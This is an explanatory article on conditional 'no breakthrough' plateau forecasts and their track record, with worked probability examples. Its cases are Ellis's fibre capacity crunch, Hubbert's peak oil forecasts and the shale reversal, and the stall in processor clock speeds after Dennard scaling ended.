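# Plateau forecasts that assume no breakthrough: their record and their use in AI forecasting

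## What a conditional plateau forecast claims

A conditional plateau forecast is a forecast that a quantity will peak or level off if there is no breakthrough. A breakthrough here means an innovation that removes or sidesteps the limit the forecaster used to calculate the plateau. People make such forecasts when growth approaches a known limit. M. King Hubbert made one about American oil production, engineers have made them about processor clock speeds, and AI researchers have made them about the gains from training ever larger language models. These forecasts are easy to misread as unconditional because most readers want to know what will happen.

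### The limit, the condition and the date

In September 2015 Andrew Ellis, a professor at Aston University in England, warned of an internet "capacity crunch". Nearly all internet traffic passes at some point through optical fibres, glass fibres that carry data as light. According to Electronic Specifier's *Internet ‘capacity crunch’ within eight years, warns academic* (2015), Ellis expected current technologies to reach their limits within eight years, after which capacity would fall behind demand "without radical developments and rapid deployment of alternatives". The warning combines a limit and a date with the condition that no breakthrough occurs.

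The limit here is physical. *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch* (Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues, 2016) lists the ways to send more data through a fibre: use a wider band of frequencies, pack more data into each part of the band, or increase the power. Each has a limit. A few tens of watts will destroy a typical telecoms fibre, and the channels begin to interfere with one another well below that power, because strong light alters the optical behaviour of the glass (the Kerr effect). If P is the signal power, a the noise from the amplifiers and b the strength of the interference, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly P / (a + bP³), leaving out smaller terms. At low power the ratio rises with P. It peaks where the interference, bP³, equals half the amplifier noise, and beyond that point extra power makes the message harder to recover.

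The no-breakthrough condition is the assumption, stated or unstated, that no innovation of a given kind arrives by a given date. Ellis stated it, though "radical developments" is a broad term. The 2016 paper lists more specific developments that might lift the limit, including signal processing that cancels some of the interference, fibres that carry several light paths side by side, and hollow-core fibres, provided their losses fall to those of ordinary glass.

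The date, September 2023, was the least certain of the forecast's three parts because it depended on traffic growth as well as on the glass fibre. In Fibre Systems' *breaking glass ceiling*, Ellis put the theoretical limits about ten years away, assuming demand kept doubling every two years. Ellis and colleagues call the precise timing "a matter for speculation".

A forecaster also has to say which quantity will level off. Once the capacity of a single fibre levels off, only a new invention can raise it, but operators can still increase the network's capacity by paying to lay more cable. Ellis acknowledged this and pointed to the cost. At a Royal Society meeting that Ellis helped to organise, other engineers had already disputed how serious the problem was (*Internet 'capacity crunch' idea challenged at UK conference*, optics.org, 2015).

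### Forecast, projection and scenario

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability. A projection is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions, with no claim that they will hold. A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future might go. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, gives similar definitions. In it, projections depend on assumptions, including ones about technology, that may or may not come true, and scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts.

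*Introduction*, an essay on the need to rethink population forecasting, points out that a projection is correct by definition unless it contains an arithmetic error, but that users still need forecasts. A conditional forecast is riskier than a projection because it claims that the world will probably follow the calculated path if the condition holds. It still claims less than an unconditional forecast, which gives the probability of the outcome across all possibilities, including a breakthrough.

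Readers have long tended to treat conditional forecasts as unconditional ones. In *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, Keyfitz (1984) traces the word "projection" to the mid-1940s, when birth rates rose unexpectedly and the official population forecasts proved badly wrong. Demand was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing, but they did not want the public to conclude that their censuses were just as unreliable. By calling the figures projections, they took responsibility only for the calculations and left users to judge what would happen. Users still read the results as forecasts, because they supposed that a census office would choose reasonable assumptions and seldom examined them. By the early 1980s, on Keyfitz's account, the United Nations had largely dropped the pretence that its projections were not forecasts, and described its middle series as the more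 likely one.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, still had the same trouble four decades later. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) renamed the "Reference case" the "Counterfactual Baseline" because people kept taking it for the agency's preferred, safest or most likely case. The method stayed the same. The baseline runs to 2050 under the laws in force in December 2025 and, according to EIA's *case descriptions* (2026), under "evolutionary technological growth", which comes close to a no-breakthrough condition. EIA's press release (2026) lists technological breakthroughs among the things its alternative pathways depend on. Anyone who reads the baseline as a forecast is therefore assuming, probably without noticing, that energy technology will not change in a revolutionary way before 2050.

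The IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* says that a projection becomes a forecast when someone, not necessarily its author, brands it "most likely". Scenarios can become forecasts in the same way, and specialists contribute to this. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that some studies use "scenario" for best guesses. Leaving the condition out of a headline can be enough to turn a conditional claim into a forecast. The report of Ellis's warning states the condition in its opening paragraph, but its headline mentions only the crunch and the eight years.

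### Three statements that sound alike

Suppose a forecaster in 2015 says, "Without a breakthrough, the capacity of a fibre will level off by 2023." The natural reading is a conditional probability, P(plateau | no breakthrough). If the forecaster puts it at 0.8, they are claiming that a plateau has an 80% chance of occurring if no breakthrough comes. They are not claiming anything about how likely a breakthrough is.

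The claim that there will be no breakthrough is separate from the claim that progress will plateau without one, and it needs separate evidence. The physics of glass bears on the conditional forecast, but whether a breakthrough comes depends on laboratories, budgets and luck. A physicist could be nearly certain that progress will plateau without a breakthrough and have no opinion on whether one is coming.

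The sentence can also be read as what logicians call a material conditional, which is false only when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false. On this reading, "if no breakthrough, then plateau" becomes true as soon as a breakthrough arrives, whatever happens to capacity afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the standard complaint that this reading makes every conditional with an unlikely "if" part likely to be true. Its example is a voter who expects the Republicans to lose and also rejects the idea that they would double income tax if they won. Her opinions are sensible, but this reading makes them inconsistent.

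Suppose the chance of no breakthrough is 0.6 and the chance of a plateau without one is 0.8. The logical statement is false only if no breakthrough comes and capacity grows anyway, which has a chance of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the statement has a probability of 0.88. The excess over 0.8 is the chance of a breakthrough times the chance that capacity would have grown without one, or 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Now suppose a forecaster thinks a breakthrough is 95% likely and a plateau without one is only 10% likely. The logical statement then has a probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.955, though almost nobody would call it a good plateau forecast.

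Philosophers disagree about what the forecast claims once a breakthrough has happened. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) quotes Frank Ramsey's view that conditionals whose "if" part we know to be false "cease to mean anything". Read as material conditionals, the kind used in formal logic, they are all true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* recounts W. V. Quine's argument that this reading also makes every statement about what would have happened true. "Capacity would have levelled off without the new fibre" and "capacity would have tripled without it" would then both be true, so the reading is useless for judging a forecaster.

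Robert Stalnaker's account fits forecasting better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the warning "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", said to someone who then keeps away. On Stalnaker's account, the warning was right if the person gets a shock in the situation most like the real one in which they do touch the wire. That depends on such things as whether the wire was live. Engineers can likewise go on measuring interference in old fibres after a new kind has replaced them. Those measurements are evidence about the limit, but much weaker evidence about when it would have been reached, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the old fibre had remained the only kind.

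A conditional forecast can also be sincere but misleading. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect a speaker to give the strongest relevant information available. A forecaster who thinks a breakthrough is very likely but publishes only "without a breakthrough, growth will stop" has not lied, but most of the audience will expect growth to stop.

### From the conditional to the unconditional forecast

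The law of total probability connects the two:

P(plateau) = P(no breakthrough) × P(plateau | no breakthrough) + P(breakthrough) × P(plateau | breakthrough)

Keep 0.6 for no breakthrough and 0.8 for a plateau without one, and let the chance of a plateau despite a breakthrough be 0.1. Then

P(plateau) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52

A reader who overlooked the condition would have taken away 80%. The forecaster's own numbers make the plateau little better than a coin toss.

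The 0.1 is the probability of a plateau even if a breakthrough occurs. Forecasters can easily forget this term, and they should rarely set it to zero. A breakthrough can come too late to affect the outcome by the stated date, or prove too expensive to deploy. The quantity can also level off for an unrelated reason. For example, Ellis and colleagues consider the possibility that people's demand for communication has been met, though they see little sign of it.

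If the probability of a plateau is 0.8 without a breakthrough and 0.1 with one, the overall probability is 0.1 + 0.7 × P(no breakthrough). That gives 0.73 when the chance of no breakthrough is 0.9, and 0.31 when it is 0.3. A plateau is more likely than not only when the chance of no breakthrough exceeds about 0.57. So two people can agree about the limit and still disagree about whether to expect a plateau, because they disagree about the chance of a breakthrough. More work on the limit will not settle that disagreement.

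Metaculus (2023), a forecasting website, collects the two conditional inputs as "conditional pairs", in which forecasters estimate the probability of an event if another event happens and if it does not. In its launch example, forecasters gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it did not. The unconditional probability must lie between 44% and 56%, so it depends little on Bing's chance of reaching that share. In the plateau example, the probabilities are 10% with a breakthrough and 80% without one, so the unconditional probability depends mostly on the chance of a breakthrough. *Possible Worlds Series* (amanda@ought) points out that such pairs also test whether a forecaster's beliefs are consistent. Someone who accepts 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1 but insists on a 0.75 chance of a plateau has to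 change at least one of the four numbers.

### Four ways it can end

By the stated date, the condition will have held or failed, and the plateau will have happened or not. The probabilities below come from the worked example.

| No-breakthrough condition | Plateau | Chance | What it shows about the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | Came | 0.48 | Evidence for the conditional claim |
| Held | Did not come | 0.12 | Evidence against it: the limit was wrong, or the date too early |
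| Failed | Came | 0.04 | Conditional claim untested; the plateau came despite a breakthrough |
| Failed | Did not come | 0.36 | Conditional claim untested; an unconditional forecast of a plateau did badly |

One result seldom shows whether a probability was right, since a forecaster who says 0.8 expects to be wrong one time in five. But it can favour one forecaster over another. A rival might agree with every number except the chance of a plateau if no breakthrough comes, which the rival puts at 0.3 instead of 0.8. If no breakthrough comes and capacity levels off, the result favours the first forecaster by 0.8 to 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1. If capacity keeps growing without a breakthrough, the result favours the rival by 0.7 to 0.2, or 3.5 to 1. If a breakthrough comes, the table calls the forecast "untested", because both forecasters gave the same probability to whatever followed and the result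 favours neither.

In the example, there is a 40% chance that a breakthrough occurs and the forecast's condition fails. Critics then tend to count the forecast as wrong, while the forecaster tends to say the plateau would have come without the invention. The critics are right if the forecaster dropped the condition and told people to expect a plateau. Otherwise the outcome supports neither side, and the scoring rule must specify how to treat a forecast whose condition failed.

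### Paradigm shifts, pretraining and reasoning models

A breakthrough can improve the method by which a field makes progress or replace it, and a replacement is usually called a "paradigm shift". The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists mostly solve puzzles within a shared framework, the paradigm, until problems it cannot handle pile up and a new framework displaces it. Forecasters use the term more loosely, for technologies as well as theories. The move from copper cables to glass fibre was a paradigm shift in this looser sense. According to Ellis and colleagues, better signalling had kept copper cables improving for about a century, until losses and limited bandwidth began to hold them back at around a billion bits per second.

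Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. For years, developers improved models chiefly by doing more pretraining, with bigger models, more text and more computing power. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. The model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. The gains from this training come from practice at solving problems and from time spent on each answer, so they can continue even if extra pretraining yields less than it used to.

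## Oil: calculating a peak from what can be recovered

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told an American Petroleum Institute meeting in San Antonio that American oil production would peak around 1965, or around 1970 if the country had a third more oil than he thought. It peaked in 1970 and then fell for most of the next four decades, and Hubbert became famous. Production began to rise again after 2008 and is now about 40% above the 1970 level. Few conditional plateau forecasts have such a long record, covering decades before the condition failed and more than a decade after.

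### How Hubbert drew the curve

Exponential growth in the use of a finite resource has to stop, and Hubbert wanted to know when. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), he calculated that American crude oil production grew by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years. The United States produced 100 million barrels in 1903. Ten doublings would multiply that by about a thousand, to 100 billion barrels a year, nearly twice what American wells had produced in total by 1956.

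Hubbert plotted annual oil production against time. The curve starts at zero, before anyone drills, and must return to zero when the oil is gone. Barrels per year multiplied by years gives barrels, so the area under the whole curve is the total amount of oil that people will ever extract, including past output. This total is called the ultimately recoverable resource.

He then needed to estimate that total. L. G. Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey, had put it at 110 billion barrels for the land area of the United States. Hubbert raised this to 130 billion, partly because recovery had improved since Weeks's estimate, and added 20 billion for offshore oil, which made 150 billion barrels.

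On Hubbert's graph, each grid rectangle stood for 25 billion barrels, so the curve for a total of 150 billion could cover only six. Wells had already produced 52.5 billion barrels, a little over two rectangles. Production was still rising, so the peak had to lie ahead, but the slow decline of ageing fields would take up much of the remaining area. Hubbert found it "almost impossible" to draw a curve that peaked at a date very different from 1965. At the 1955 rate of 2.42 billion barrels a year, the country would have produced half of the 150 billion barrels by the spring of 1965, which is consistent with his date.

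He drew a second curve in case his total was 50 billion barrels too low. The extra oil, equal to eight East Texas fields, delayed the peak by only five years, to about 1970.

Hubbert drew these curves by hand. Some later accounts, including *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, describe them as logistic curves, which come from a standard equation for growth that slows as it nears a ceiling. Richard Duncan corrected this mistake in a 2005 letter in the Oil & Gas Journal, *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*. Hubbert's curve for the United States is not symmetrical about its peak, as a logistic production curve would be.

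He applied the same method to world oil and American natural gas. For world oil, he used a recoverable total of 1,250 billion barrels and assumed that production would rise to about two and a half times its level at the time, which put the peak at about 2000. For American natural gas, he used a recoverable total of 850 trillion cubic feet and assumed a maximum of about 14 trillion cubic feet a year, which put the peak at about 1970.

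### The logistic equation

In later work Hubbert did use a logistic equation. Oil & Gas Journal's *World's oil production peak reckoned in near future* gives the form in his 1982 paper:

dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/Q∞)

Q is the total produced so far, Q∞ is the ultimately recoverable resource, and dQ/dt is production per year. Early on, when Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and production grows exponentially at the rate r. As Q rises, the bracket shrinks towards zero. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* interprets the factor Q as the size of the oil economy, including its equipment and customers, and the bracket as the growing difficulty of extracting what remains. The product is largest when Q is half of Q∞, so in this model production peaks when half the recoverable oil has been produced.

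The solution is Q(t) = Q∞ / (1 + a·e^(−rt)), where the constant a depends on the starting point. The peak comes at t = ln(a)/r, and production at the peak is rQ∞/4. The physicist Alfred Cavallo, in Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s model* (2005), reports the values that Hubbert fitted in 1962 to half a century of American data: Q∞ = 170 billion barrels, a = 46.8 and r = 0.0687, counting time from the middle of 1910. (The article prints 0.687, a slipped decimal point that would put the peak in 1916.) Then

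t = ln(46.8) / 0.0687 = 3.846 / 0.0687 ≈ 56 years

which puts the peak in the middle of 1966, at 0.0687 × 170 / 4 ≈ 2.9 billion barrels a year.

Hubbert believed that fitting the curve to past production could also show the total recoverable oil. Cavallo tested this by refitting the same data with totals from 150 to 600 billion barrels. The fit (r², where 1 is perfect) stayed between 0.9946 and 0.9991, so production up to 1961 was about as consistent with 600 billion barrels as with 150 billion.

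The peak date is much less sensitive to the total. If Q∞ doubles while early growth stays the same, the parameter a doubles too, and the peak comes later by ln(2)/r, or about ten years. For 350 billion barrels, roughly twice Hubbert's total, Cavallo puts the peak in 1982. A forecaster could be wrong about the total by a factor of two and miss the date by little more than a decade, so a correct date is weak evidence that the total was right.

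### What Hubbert said about new technology

Hubbert's 1956 reserve figures covered oil "producible by methods now in use", which he said recovered only about a third of the oil underground. At that recovery rate, 150 billion recoverable barrels implies about 450 billion in the ground. Recovering half instead of a third would raise the recoverable total to 225 billion without any new discoveries.

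He expected recovery to improve, because engineers were getting better at forcing extra oil out of old fields, for example by flooding them with water. But the process was slow, so he doubted that progress over "the next 10 or 15 years" would move the date of the peak much. He thought it would more probably make the decline afterwards gentler.

So Hubbert stated the no-breakthrough condition for the amount of oil. For the date of the peak, he went further and predicted that better recovery would come too slowly to matter before about 1966 to 1971. He only implied the condition for the rest of the curve, which falls towards zero over many decades, and he gave no probability that somebody would learn to produce oil from rock outside his inventory. *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, a later article for petroleum geologists in AAPG Explorer, quotes his main sentence about the 1965 peak but inserts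 a bracketed reference to then-current technology that is not in the original.

One of Hubbert's own examples showed that a new search method could reverse a decline in production. Oil production in Illinois rose after 1905, then dwindled for about 25 years because prospectors had found most of the fields they could detect from surface rocks. In 1937 they began searching again with seismographs, which can trace rock layers underground, and by 1940 production had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert explained this and even allowed for a third cycle in Illinois, but he drew a single peak for the whole country.

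Deming (2023) goes too far in arguing, in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, that this flaw left the model with little or no predictive value from the start. The Illinois example shows that an unconditional forecast also needed an estimate of the chance of another invention like the seismograph, but it does not show that the national curve was wrong for a country that kept its existing methods.

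### How the forecast did

Hubbert's own estimate of total recoverable oil gave a peak in 1965. The famous date came from another curve, which he offered as an allowance for error. Even that later date was a bold forecast. According to Cavallo, American wells produced 7.1 million barrels a day in 1962 and could have produced another 3.6 million if regulators had allowed it. With so much spare capacity, most people thought a peak within ten years was unrealistic.

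Geology and economics both helped Hubbert's forecast. Discoveries in the 48 contiguous states (the "lower 48") had peaked in the late 1930s, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* points out, and production peaked about three decades later. Cavallo adds that demand was growing quickly, markets were stable and cheap imports were available to fill the gap. Hubbert's model left out prices, a simplification that APS's *Pedagogical Energy Modeling* calls "somewhat valid" before the 1973 oil embargo because the price had hardly moved.

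Hubbert's forecast put the peak too low. His higher curve showed production of 3 billion barrels a year in 1970, or 8.2 million a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. The official production figure in EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2010* is 9.64 million barrels a day, nearly 20% more. Hubbert's estimate left out Alaska, but that explains little of the gap, because the lower 48 states alone produced 9.41 million barrels a day, about 15% above the forecast.

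American oil output declined much more slowly than Hubbert forecast. By 2000 it was 2.3 times the forecast, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking*. AAPG Explorer describes the excess since 1985 as slight and attributes most of it to Alaska and wells far offshore. The two sources probably disagree partly because they use different curves, since Hubbert's curve for 200 billion barrels is higher and therefore closer to actual output. Hubbert had said that better recovery would soften the decline, but he included this effect in neither curve. Claerbout and Muir found in *Hubbert math* that most applications of the logistic model, including Hubbert's, fit better with separate rates for growth and decline.

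Hubbert's forecast for American natural gas was also more accurate about the date of the peak than about its height. He forecast a peak of 14 trillion cubic feet a year in 1970, and production reached a peak of more than 20 trillion in 1973. By then he had revised the forecast to about 18 trillion in 1975, according to *M. King Hubbert, “Peak Oil,” and U.S. Energy Policy*. Shale gas has since raised production far above all these figures. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that exports of liquefied natural gas alone will average 18 billion cubic feet a day in 2026. That is about 6.6 trillion a year, nearly half of the peak Hubbert originally forecast for the country's entire production.

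Hubbert's world forecast failed early and by a wide margin. He expected production to peak at about 12.5 billion barrels a year. Production passed that level in 1966 and reached 35.2 billion in 2016, according to *A critique of Hubbert’s model for peak oil*. The later figures include liquids from natural gas, which Hubbert excluded, but those cannot account for a nearly threefold difference. If his estimate of total recoverable oil had been right, such fast extraction would have brought the peak forward to well before 2000.

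The overshoot happened because Hubbert's world total was too low. He had just raised the estimate for the Middle East from 155 to 375 billion barrels, and he called the new number a rough order of magnitude. A breakthrough does not explain the overshoot, which began only ten years after the forecast, within the period in which he expected better recovery to make little difference to American production.

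### Later forecasts of a world peak

Hubbert kept raising his estimate of the world's recoverable oil, but his forecast date for peak production hardly moved. He told Congress in *Testimony to Hearing on the National Energy Conservation Policy Act of 1974* (Hubbert, 1974) that the world might have as much as 2,100 billion barrels, in which case production would peak in about 2000.

In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two veterans of the oil industry, forecast that world oil production would peak shortly after 2000 and then decline irreversibly. Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, reached a similar conclusion and later predicted that the peak would fall on Thanksgiving Day 2005. Total production did not begin a lasting decline at either time. World crude output rose from 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 to 34 billion in 2018, according to Deming.

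Even with more data, the method gave a total well below the amount of oil already known to exist. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* includes a logistic curve fitted to world production up to 2016. The fit looks very good, and it gives total production of about 1,920 billion barrels and a peak in 2001. But the world had already produced 1,423 billion barrels by 2016 and had another 1,707 billion in proven reserves, which makes more than 3,100 billion before counting any future discoveries.

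Production can also fall for reasons unrelated to geology. In May 2026, by EIA's estimate, Middle Eastern producers had shut in 10.9 million barrels a day because war had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. That fall does not confirm forecasts that oil would run short for lack of recoverable reserves.

### Oil from rock that Hubbert did not count

In an ordinary oil field, oil has collected in porous rock, and much of it can flow to a well drilled straight down. Shale and similar rocks hold oil in pores so small and poorly connected that very little reaches such a well. Drillers now run the well sideways through the oil-bearing layer, often for a mile or more, and pump in water and sand at a pressure high enough to crack the rock. The sand props the cracks open, and oil flows along them to the well.

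This combination of horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing raised the amount of oil that companies could recover, though the amount in the ground stayed the same. It therefore enlarged the area under Hubbert's curve, whether or not it counts as a breakthrough.

American oil output fell to 4.95 million barrels a day in 2008 and rose the next year for the first time since 1991, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Annual crude output passed its 1970 level in 2018. The department's *Annual Petroleum Production in the United States More Than Doubled* (2019) reports that output including natural gas liquids had already passed its previous record in 2014. According to Deming's figures, American wells had produced 239 billion barrels by the end of 2021, 39 billion more than Hubbert's higher estimate of their total production over all time.

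US crude oil production averaged 13.7 million barrels a day in the first half of 2026, equal to the record average for 2025, according to EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026). By October EIA expected an average of 13.9 million for the whole of 2026 and 14.3 million for 2027. About half of production comes from the Permian region of Texas and New Mexico, a centre of shale drilling.

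Forecasts can change direction even within a year. In January EIA (2026) had expected output to fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027. Oil prices then rose, and EIA attributes the growth in the Permian to those higher prices. The amount of recoverable oil depends on price as well as technology, and high prices can also encourage companies to develop new methods.

In 1957, within a year of Hubbert's talk, Richard Gonzalez identified its weak assumption, the total amount of recoverable oil. He wrote that estimates of 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low because of better production techniques and further discoveries, and he cited a government figure of 300 billion as reasonable. That was a better estimate of the total than Hubbert's, but production still peaked in 1970 and stayed below that level for almost half a century. Anyone planning for the 1970s or 1980s needed to know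 the date of the peak more than the total.

### Did "conventional" oil follow the forecast?

Hubbert's defenders reply that he was forecasting conventional oil, which companies produce from ordinary reservoirs by established methods, and that production of this oil did follow his curve. Deffeyes's *Hubbert's Peak* (2004) describes the two American totals as oil produced "by conventional means". The 1956 paper gives this reading some support, because Hubbert counted crude oil that existing methods could produce and listed oil shale and tar sands separately.

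The recent boom came from fracturing, which releases oil that is already liquid. Oil shale, which is easily confused with this source, is rock containing solid organic matter that yields oil when heated. Hubbert put American oil shale at 1,000 billion barrels, so he knew that other sources might replace crude oil, but he did not list the one that later reversed the American decline.

The best numerical evidence for the defence comes from the lower 48 states. Resilience's *M. King Hubbert's Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* describes a logistic curve fitted only to production from 1942 to 1970. The curve predicted 78.5 billion barrels of later production over the period examined, about 1% below the actual 79.5 billion. But the comparison leaves out Alaska and stops before the shale boom. The fitted total of 196 billion barrels is also well above the 170 billion that Hubbert gave Congress for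 the same area in 1974.

The claim about world production is weaker. *Another wake up call for the world's biggest oil junkie* credits Hubbert with correctly predicting, in 1976, a 2005 peak in conventional oil. Checking that requires deciding which oil counts as conventional. Oil from far offshore, for instance, comes from ordinary reservoirs that drillers in 1956 could not reach. If forecasters can reclassify each new source as "unconventional" after it starts producing, almost any production record will fit the forecast. Excluding oil shale and tar sands is fair because Hubbert listed them separately in advance. He did not exclude liquid oil in shale, except through the general reference to existing methods.

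Critics of the defence also point out that people, including Hubbert himself, used the forecast to predict total supply. Hubbert told Congress in 1974 that a child born in the mid-1930s would, with a normal lifespan, see the United States consume most of its oil. He did not limit this claim to conventional oil or to the methods of the day. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that their oil and natural gas were "simply running out", and that world production could probably keep rising for only another six or eight years. The columnist Anthony Lewis wrote that the government had based its energy policy on Hubbert's thesis.

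A policy of that kind depends on how much fuel people can buy and at what price, and the type of rock the oil came from matters little to motorists. Frederic Murphy, an official at the EIA, raised this problem at a 1980 symposium, whose proceedings the National Bureau of Standards published as *Oil and Gas Supply Modeling*. He called Hubbert's forecast of the American peak "remarkably accurate" but noted that the model ignored price. He thought the right question was how much oil it would be profitable to produce over a range of prices.

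Prices since then have depended on much more than depletion. The price of an American oil futures contract fell below zero for a day in April 2020, when the pandemic cut demand and traders ran out of storage. The international benchmark price averaged $114 a barrel in September 2026 because of the war in the Middle East, even though American production was near its record.

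## Processor chips: one limit that held and one that did not

Engineers had foreseen limits on both the clock speed of processors and how small chips could get, but only the limit on clock speed held. Clock speeds had risen steeply until November 2004, when Intel introduced the Pentium 4 570J, which ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 3.8 billion ticks a second. Intel did not announce a processor with a standard clock speed of 4.0 GHz until June 2014, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade At The Ceiling* (2014). Intel made the 570J with a 90-nanometre process, although in 1999 the industry's own engineers had warned that chips might stop shrinking near 100 nanometres by 2005.

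### How shrinking made chips faster without more heat

A transistor is an electrical switch. A voltage on its gate, which is separated from the current by a thin layer of insulation, turns the current on or off. Signals have to pass through a chain of transistors during each tick of a processor's clock, so transistors that switch faster allow a faster clock.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published the rule now called Dennard scaling. If engineers divide every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, the transistor becomes faster while the power per unit of chip area stays constant. Kogge (2018) derives the rule in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*.

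The gate's capacitance is the charge it needs per volt. It is proportional to the gate's length times its width, divided by the thickness of the insulation, so it changes by (1/S × 1/S) / (1/S), or 1/S. The current is proportional to

width / (length × thickness) × (V − Vt)²

where V is the supply voltage and Vt is the threshold voltage, at which the transistor starts to conduct. The fraction grows by S and the squared term shrinks by S², so the current also changes by 1/S.

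The delay, which is the time the current takes to deliver the charge, equals capacitance times voltage divided by current. It changes by a factor of (1/S × 1/S) / (1/S), or 1/S, so the clock can run S times as fast. Power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × clock speed, so it changes by a factor of 1/S × 1/S² × S, or 1/S². The transistor's area changes by the same factor, so the power per unit of area stays the same.

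Chipmakers usually cut the dimensions by 30% in each generation, which makes S about 1.4. According to *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999), the clock then runs 43% faster, and each transistor takes up half the area and uses half the power. A chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors, all of them faster, and give off no more heat.

### The step that failed

The derivation requires the threshold voltage to fall along with the supply voltage. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that this leakage would not scale with the transistor's other properties.

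Borkar estimated how fast leakage would grow. He started with a threshold of 450 millivolts and reduced it by 15% per generation, which made the first cut about 68 millivolts. He assumed that leakage on a chip at 100°C would increase tenfold for every 100 millivolts taken off the threshold, so the first cut would multiply it by 10^0.68, or nearly five. The total width of the transistors on a chip was also growing. Borkar concluded that a chip's leakage power would rise about fivefold per generation, while the power used for useful switching stayed constant.

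Designers could not accept that for long, so they stopped lowering the threshold voltage. They then could not lower the supply voltage much either, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the two. Kogge dates the break to 2004, when supply voltages stopped falling and chips reached the limit of what cooling could handle. The table shows what happens if the clock still speeds up by S.

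| Quantity | Voltage falls by S | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/S | 1/S |
| Clock speed | S | S |
| Power per transistor | 1/S² | 1 |
| Area per transistor | 1/S² | 1/S² |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | S² |

With the voltage fixed, each transistor uses as much power as before in a smaller space. At S = 1.4, the heat from each square centimetre doubles every generation.

Real chips fell between the two columns. Kogge estimates that voltage fell as 1/S^0.7 before 2004 and as 1/S^0.2 afterwards. If clock speed rises by a factor of S, power per unit of area grows by S^0.6 (about 23% per generation) in the earlier period and by S^1.6 (about 74%) in the later one. After 2004, chipmakers instead held clock speed roughly constant, which lowers the later figure to about S^0.6.

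### Forecasts of 10 and 30 GHz

Borkar, who directed circuit research at Intel, warned in 1999 about the growing power use of processors. Clock speeds had been doubling every generation, faster than Dennard scaling alone allows, because designers were also dividing the work into shorter steps, and chips were getting larger. If these trends continued, he calculated, a processor's power would rise from 100 watts to about 2,000 watts in 2010, or about 10,000 watts if voltages stopped falling. Some chips already gave off more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate.

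Borkar did not expect anyone to build a 2,000-watt processor. His projection showed that at least one of the trends had to stop, but not which one. He proposed limiting chip size and continuing to lower the voltage. He did not forecast that clock speeds would level off.

Other people kept forecasting much faster clocks. According to Semiconductor Engineering, there were predictions in 2002 of 30 GHz processors by 2010. The most detailed forecasts came from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which experts from industry, government and universities set out what chipmaking would need over the next 15 years. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, a 2000 update, reprints the 1999 edition's figures. Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) gives the 2001 figures, and slides by Peter Zeitzoff give the 2003 figures. The last set comes from the *International Technology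 Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (ITRS, 2007).

For comparison, the last column of the table gives the standard clock speeds of Intel's fastest desktop processors up to 2014, as reported by Semiconductor Engineering. The final entry is the range given in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Edition Executive Summary*, the successor to the ITRS. All speeds are in GHz.

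| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | 2007 edition | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 10 (for 2011) | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | under 4 |
| 2015 | 13.5 (for 2014) | 28.8 (for 2016) | 33.4 | 8.5 | 4.0 (in 2014) |
| Later | – | – | 53.2 (for 2018) | 14.3 (for 2022) | 4 to 6 (in 2020) |

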